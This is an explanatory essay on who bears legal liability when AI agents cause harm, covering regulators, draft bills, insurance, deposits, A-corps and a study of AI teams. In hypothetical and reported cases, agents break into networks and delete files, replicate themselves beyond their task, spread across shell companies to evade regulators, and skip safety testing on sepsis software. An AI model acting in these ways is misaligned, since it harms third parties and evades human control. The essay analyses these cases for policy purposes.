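Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk assessment can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Such a record would name a human, though its main purpose would be to protect the company. In a letter of August 7, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain by September 7 who at the company could authorize tests with reduced safeguards, whether staff had followed its approval procedures, and what accountability followed if they hadn't.

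Her first question comes closer to establishing useful personal responsibility than naming a human for every agent would. The person who approves a dangerous test can insist on checking the internet connection first, while someone assigned to one of hundreds of agents could do little once the test was running. EU rules on trading algorithms already require someone to authorize each deployment.

### What the British regulator asked in October

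Axios reported in August that more than a dozen US state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that they were considering investigations under existing law. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced on October 8 that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about how they test and use agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

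The same day, the ICO asked developers, deployers and other experts for evidence about how they handle agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. One issue is who counts as the "controller", the person or organization that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. When one company's agent picks up an address and passes it to another company's agent, each company may claim that the other was the controller. The document does not bind anyone, but the replies will inform a statutory code that the ICO can take into account when it enforces the law.

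The ICO mostly places responsibility on organizations. An earlier ICO report, quoted in JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, stated that AI agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". This wording moves from human to organizational responsibility without identifying which human is responsible. Many organizations must appoint a data protection officer, but that officer advises and monitors, and the organization remains liable. The ICO's powers are also limited to personal data. If an agent breaks into a company and copies only its software, the ICO may have little to investigate.

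### American bills that would make developers pay

Rossini (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*) finds that the law still has serious gaps, above all for the companies that develop AI models. Two drafts in Congress target these developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for strangers harmed by an agent to sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026.

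The SAFE AI Act seems the better fit for the testing incidents. Hugging Face would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI had wanted the attack, and OpenAI could not use a lack of intent as a defense. The Act would also put the loss on the company that chose to run the test. The case for it is less clear when someone other than the developer is running the model. A business might download an open model, remove its safeguards and connect it to a payment system. If the original developer had to pay for all the resulting harm, the business would have little reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover the money from it. Warner's AI AGENT Act would not settle this question either, because it does not divide losses. None of these bills is law.

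The table compares the rules by whether they require a named human, who pays, and which problems they leave unsolved. Those problems are mostly a lack of money, a dispute among several parties, or a lack of proof.

| Rule | Must a natural person be named? | Who pays | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | No | Whoever the contract binds, usually the agent's user | No money if the user is broke; no help for strangers to the contract |
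| UNCITRAL's Model Law | No | The user of the system | No force until a country enacts it; possible disputes over what the other side should have noticed |
| Vicarious liability | No, but an employee must have done wrong | The employer | No money if no employee erred |
| California's AB 316 | No | Any defendant liable under other law | No proof of fault or foreseeability; several parties can blame one another |
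| EU Product Liability Directive | No | The developer, or an importer or representative | No money for companies or for purely financial loss |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes, for high-risk systems, but not publicly | The deployer pays fines | No money for victims; no duty until December 2027 at the earliest |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No, though it recommends clear human responsibilities | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | Voluntary, with no new claim for victims |
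| China's rules on AI services and personal data | Only at companies with data on more than a million people | Usually the company; responsible individuals can also be fined | Poor fit for agents that act instead of producing content |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No | Whoever broke the law | No proof of intent |
| UK data protection law | No, though some organizations need a data protection officer | The organization in control of the data | Several parties may dispute control; no cover for other kinds of data |
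| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not for its liability rule, which targets developers | The developer | Not law; several parties may have changed or misused the model |

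## Would a company, an insurer or the agent itself bear responsibility better?

One of the most common gaps in existing law is that the liable party can't afford to pay, and naming a responsible human does little to close it. A victim who loses $2 million and finds an owner with $20,000 can question the owner, and perhaps see them punished, but will recover almost nothing. Companies and insurers can usually pay more, and some scholars propose that the agent itself hold assets that a court could take. But a party that can pay may be unable to stop the agent or have little reason to try, so these alternatives also have to be judged on the other three jobs.

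### Making a company pay without proof of fault

In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When the refund agent charged Bob $5,000, that person was probably Alice, because she could have denied the agent access to the charging function at almost no cost. If the same agent misread one request in a thousand at every shop that used it, the supplier should pay, because it could correct the fault once for all of them.

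If a court wrongly holds an agent's supplier responsible instead of the shop that uses it, or the reverse, the damage is limited because the two have a contract. For example, a supplier that must pay for wrongful charges can refuse to serve shops that leave the charging function on. The legal rule matters more when an agent harms a stranger, who has no contract with either of them.

Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. If the company pays regardless of fault, it can work out for itself which precautions are worth the money. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and a $5,000 safety check would halve that chance:

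1% × $2 million = $20,000 a year without the check

0.5% × $2 million = $10,000 a year with it

The company saves $10,000 by spending $5,000, so it buys the check. It also has a reason not to run the agent if the agent earns less than $15,000 a year, which is the $5,000 check plus the remaining $10,000 in expected losses. Under a negligence rule, a company that bought the check might owe nothing for the accidents that still happened, so it could profit from an agent that did more harm than good.

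The calculation fails if the company has only $20,000, because it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is $200 a year without the check and $100 with it, so spending $5,000 on the check would save it only $100. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Its victims go unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent the harm.

Owners can arrange this deliberately. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner named Carlton divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. In 1966 the state's highest court ruled that this was not enough by itself to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Carlton had to put two taxis into each company, but an operator of AI agents might only have to pay a registration fee to set one up. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an extreme version, in which one company creates another to do something illegal and the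 second then ceases to exist.

One remedy is to extend liability to a party with more money, such as the developer. Blycha and colleagues would also let the law hold an agent's registered owner liable for any copy the agent makes outside the register. That would stop an owner from denying responsibility for the copies, but it wouldn't make the owner any more able to pay.

### Insurance or a deposit

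Most countries require drivers to carry insurance because many could not pay for a serious injury they caused. A similar law would require people to insure certain kinds of agents before running them. After an accident, the insurer would pay the victim up to the policy's limit and could raise the owner's premium or refuse to renew.

Insurance can restore the incentive that a judgment-proof owner lacks. In the example above, an insurer would have to charge $20,000 a year for an agent without the safety check and $10,000 for one with it, before adding its own costs and profit. An owner with $20,000 would have a good reason to buy the check, or might decide that the agent wasn't worth running. This works only if the insurer can verify the check, because otherwise it has to charge careful and careless owners the same.

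A deposit is simpler: the owner pays money to a court or registrar before starting the agent, and a victim with a valid claim collects from it. Nobody has to search for the owner's bank account, and no insurer has to estimate the risk. But if the deposit had to be large enough to cover a $2 million loss, only rich people and companies could run agents, while a small deposit would cover only small losses. The surety bond in Werbach's highest tier of registration is a compromise, because the guarantor pays the victim first and can later demand the money back from the owner.

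American insurers have been moving away from covering this risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to the general liability policies most businesses carry. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broad version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal or advertising injury, which in these policies includes libel.

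Both versions of the exclusion readily apply to AI agents, because they define generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including code. If a small business had run MJ Rathbun and Shambaugh had sued the business for libel, a policy with either exclusion would probably not have covered the claim. Even without these exclusions, a general liability policy would often not cover a claim that an agent lost a customer's money, because such policies rarely cover purely financial loss.

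The exclusions are optional, but *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that insurers had shown great interest and that Verisk, the forms' publisher, expected them to adopt the exclusions quickly. Insurers may still cover AI under separate policies. Fenwick compares the exclusions to the history of cyber insurance, where insurers found that old policies might unintentionally cover hacking, then excluded it, and then sold separate policies for it. An insurer that excludes a risk from a general policy can price it properly in a separate one.

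Until those special policies are common, though, a compulsory insurance law could in effect ban some agents. If no insurer will cover an agent that trades shares or changes medical records, nobody could lawfully run it. That might be the right result for a very dangerous agent, but it would leave the decision to insurers, who may refuse a risk simply because they lack data about it.

Agents also share faults, which makes them harder to insure than human drivers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $2 million loss. It should expect about ten losses a year:

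1,000 × 1% × $2 million = $20 million

If an insurer covers 1,000 agents whose accidents are independent, it can collect the expected losses in premiums and keep a reserve for bad years. If all the agents run on one model and a single flaw affects them, the insurer could owe $2 billion at once. American law addresses a comparable risk by requiring nuclear plant operators to buy a set amount of insurance and making all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that insurance covers.

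An insurer is easy to find and is the best able of these parties to pay. It can refuse to cover an agent that has no spending limit, but it can't stop one in the middle of an attack. Its influence on the owner depends on how well the premium reflects the owner's conduct.

### Arresting a ship, and perhaps an agent

Maritime law lets creditors collect from an absent owner through the ship. If the owner hasn't paid for fuel, the supplier can ask a court at one of the ship's next ports to arrest the ship, which stops it from leaving. Owners usually free it within days by giving a guarantee, often from their insurer. If nobody comes forward, the court sells the ship and divides the money among the creditors. Some claims, such as those for crew wages or collision damage, stay with the ship even if the owner sells it.

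Courts have sometimes described a ship itself as the wrongdoer. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the government's seizure of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had fired on other vessels, although its owners were innocent. The ship was seized because it was the asset within reach, not because anyone thought it had intended anything.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for agents with no identifiable owner. They imagine an agent that pays for its own servers from its earnings, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A court could give judgment against the agent, seize its working capital, or "arrest" its core software.

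Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, rather than as something based on consciousness. An agent could therefore be subject to sanctions without gaining a right to vote. It would need a stable address, such as a registration or a cryptographic identifier, so that people could identify it and enforce its obligations. Hadfield and Koh's model of the agent as a legal person is similar.

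The comparison with ships works better for an agent's money than for its software. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent's software may be worth nothing at auction if anyone can download the same model, and seizing one copy doesn't stop the others. An agent's money can't be copied, but a court can usually reach it only through a bank, a currency exchange or another company that obeys court orders. If only the agent holds the key to a digital wallet, the court may have to wait until the agent tries to spend the money through such a company.

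Blycha and colleagues similarly conclude that the law can control an agent copied outside a legal register only by revoking the registration of the agent that made it, or where banks, airlines and other businesses refuse to deal with the copy. They suggest requiring registered agents to report any unregistered ones they encounter. That could help expose an agent that trades with others but would do little about one that only publishes insults.

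The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). A law requiring the agent to hold capital would give it money to lose. The lack of a body is a more serious problem for deterrence, because a court has no further penalty to threaten once the agent has lost everything.

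### A company run by agents

Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have no owner, while *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal identity for agents that have one. It begins with the example of a user who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open models to look for nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI wants to know why the user's house has been using a defense contractor's network. The open models no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent approved the connection.

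*How to Count AIs* separates two problems, thin and thick identity. Thin identity means connecting each action to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with reasonably consistent goals, so that the law can impose consequences on the right one.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity, which ties an agent to a human, is necessary but not enough. The human may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a rich owner who lives nearby can't watch every decision, because an agent that needed constant watching would hardly be worth having. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder for private reasons. If the law could punish only Walmart, the person best able to prevent the crime would go unpunished.

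They use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the law must also identify the right agent. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, always punishing Anna for what Betty does will never change Betty's behavior. But if each twin is content as long as either one succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. An outsider can't easily tell which situation applies to a swarm of agents.

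Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. A human creates the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
3. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds that key can spend the A-corp's money and sign its contracts.
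4. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One token might allow an agent to inspect network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100.
5. A bank or shop checks the token against a public registry. If the agent tries to exceed its limits, the check fails, as a card payment does above the cardholder's credit limit.
6. If the check succeeds, the act legally belongs to the A-corp, which can't escape by blaming a sub-agent.
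7. A victim can sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. A court can also make the owner pay personally in some cases, for instance if the A-corp had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud.
8. Eventually the law would require agents to use A-corps for economically significant actions and require businesses to check their credentials.

The registry and the signed tokens provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop because agents need money for computing power. Suppose one agent is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another, with a different prompt, is trying to send the same user to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp's key, it has a reason to let the second compare taxi fares but not buy tickets. A manager that trusts the wrong agents will lose the A-corp's money, and badly run A-corps will go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors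 to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so that a damages award would affect the agents that could have prevented the harm.

This depends on agents acting to protect the A-corp's future. An agent that only has to book a flight by tonight loses little if the A-corp goes bankrupt tomorrow. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal payoffs change. This is evidence that models respond to incentives presented to them, but weaker evidence that agents would protect a company's money over months or years.

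An owner who dislikes how the AI uses the A-corp's money might also take it all out as dividends and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. That preserves human control but may leave nothing for a later victim. They would still limit the owner's liability by default, partly to encourage people to use A-corps and partly because making owners pay for harm they couldn't prevent deters nobody. The second reason leaves out compensation, which a victim needs whether or not it deters anyone. They say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

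### People behind the company, and companies behind the company

After the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied in *Of, for, and by the people* that people would use robots with legal personality to avoid liability. A manufacturer could let its robot take the blame, and if the robot violated somebody's rights, there could be no effective way to hold it to account. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) makes the same point about a self-driving car with legal personality. The manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

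Legal persons without enough money have left creditors unpaid before. The International Tin Council, which governments created to stabilize the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors tried to collect from the member states, but Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the debts belonged to the Council alone. The governments eventually paid part of the debt in a settlement.

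An A-corp reduces this risk by identifying its owner, though that person could be a front, like the nominee directors of Sark. Argentina's government would go further with a 2026 bill allowing "non-human corporations" run by AI, with or without human shareholders. But *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative to sign where the law requires a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If that liability doesn't cover harm the company causes years later, it would not help most victims.

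Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre raise a newer objection in a paper on AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps. Markovic (2026) summarizes their scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organizations governed by software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves money to sister companies and creates new companies to hold it.

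Copying a company doesn't copy its money, so a group with $500,000 still has $500,000 after dividing it among 50 companies. Courts can also reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat creditors, but a reversal can take months, and software can move the money again in seconds. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating too many. Their example of the twins suggests that it would be better to treat sister companies with the same goals as one agent and hold all of them liable. But shared goals could be hard to prove. Hoel and Aguirre warn that the evidence of an M-corp's intentions might be spread across millions or even billions of documents.

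They also argue that fines alone deter badly. Suppose an illegal scheme would earn an M-corp $3 million, the fine is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent:

20% × $10 million = $2 million

The M-corp expects a net gain of $1 million. The manager of an ordinary company might do the same calculation but would also have to consider the risk of prison. A legislature could raise the fine above $15 million to make the scheme unprofitable, but that works only if the M-corp has that much money.

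According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want an identifiable person behind every company who controls it and answers for what it does. Their rule would restore the threat of prison, but only for someone who controls the company in practice. They admit they don't know how to stop people from renting themselves out for this role. It's also unclear how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

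### One agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens when one member of a team of AI agents has responsibility for safety. In the main experiment, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software that treated only 27 of them would break the budget:

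(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Teams usually made worse choices than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models.

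In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would miss sick patients. This may explain the gap between teams and single agents, since differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84 percent of it. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s.

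The researchers then had the manager appoint one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more dependable, since the safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, nor did telling agents to report their concerns to the manager.

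On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them. The combination again worked best, though on one model it only partly closed the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

The sepsis result supports giving one member of a team both responsibility for the whole system and the power to change it. That fits the case for a ship's master and counts against rules that make everyone responsible. But the safety lead was an AI agent that worked inside the team at the team's speed. It faced no fine, lawsuit or prison sentence, so the experiment is not evidence that threatening a human with these penalties would have the same effect. A human watching nine agents from outside would also have far less time to read their code. If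 anything, the result suggests giving another agent part of the job of intervening.

### A $2 million loss and an owner with $20,000

Dana, a hypothetical freelance designer, has $20,000, including $5,000 in an account that her AI agent uses to buy computing time. While looking for cheaper servers, the agent breaks into a small factory's network and deletes the files that run its machines, costing the factory $2 million. The table covers the case where a court holds the responsible party under each option liable for the whole loss, and it leaves out legal costs.

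| Who or what answers | What the factory receives | Can the factory find them? | Can they stop the agent? | Reason to take care beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, as the named human | $20,000 (1%) | Yes, if the record is honest | Only if she notices in time | Her savings, and any personal penalty |
| A company Dana owns, holding the $5,000 | $5,000 (0.25%) | Yes | Only if Dana notices in time | At most $5,000 |
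| The agent's developer, with ample funds | $2 million (100%) | Usually, unless the model is open | Sometimes, by cutting off access to the model | Strong for the developer, weaker for Dana |
| An insurer, with a $1 million limit, plus Dana | $1.02 million (51%) | Yes, if a register lists the policy | No, but it can demand limits in advance | Depends on the premium |
| Dana, with a $10,000 deposit | $20,000 (1%), half of it already set aside | Yes | Only if Dana notices in time | Her savings, and any personal penalty |
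| The agent itself, under arrest | $5,000 (0.25%) | Only through its bank or server company | Yes, once the server company obeys the court | Unproven |
| An A-corp holding the $5,000 | $5,000, or $20,000 if a court also reaches Dana | Yes | Limits on its tokens may block some acts | Unproven for the agent; at most $5,000 for Dana |

Only the developer and the insurer would pay the factory more than 1 percent of its loss, because they add money to Dana's $20,000. The deposit comes out of that $20,000, so it adds nothing. Forming a company makes the factory worse off, because it protects three-quarters of Dana's savings. An A-corp has the same weakness unless the law also requires it to carry insurance. With a $2 million policy, it could pay in full, and it could also keep a signed record of what each agent did.

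Making the developer pay looks best for the factory but could be hard to sustain. If each customer pays $200 a year, one $2 million loss uses up the annual revenue from 10,000 customers. The developer would probably raise its prices, limit what the agent can do on other people's networks, or require customers like Dana to buy insurance. The limits might well prevent another break-in. If Dana had used a free open model, its developer might have earned nothing from her and had no way to restrict her agent.

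None of these options works well if Dana stays anonymous and never registers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Britain also has a partial remedy for this problem on the roads. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers with money from insurers, who pass the cost on to motorists with policies. A similar fund could compensate the factory, but people who had registered and insured their agents would be paying for the harm Dana's agent caused.
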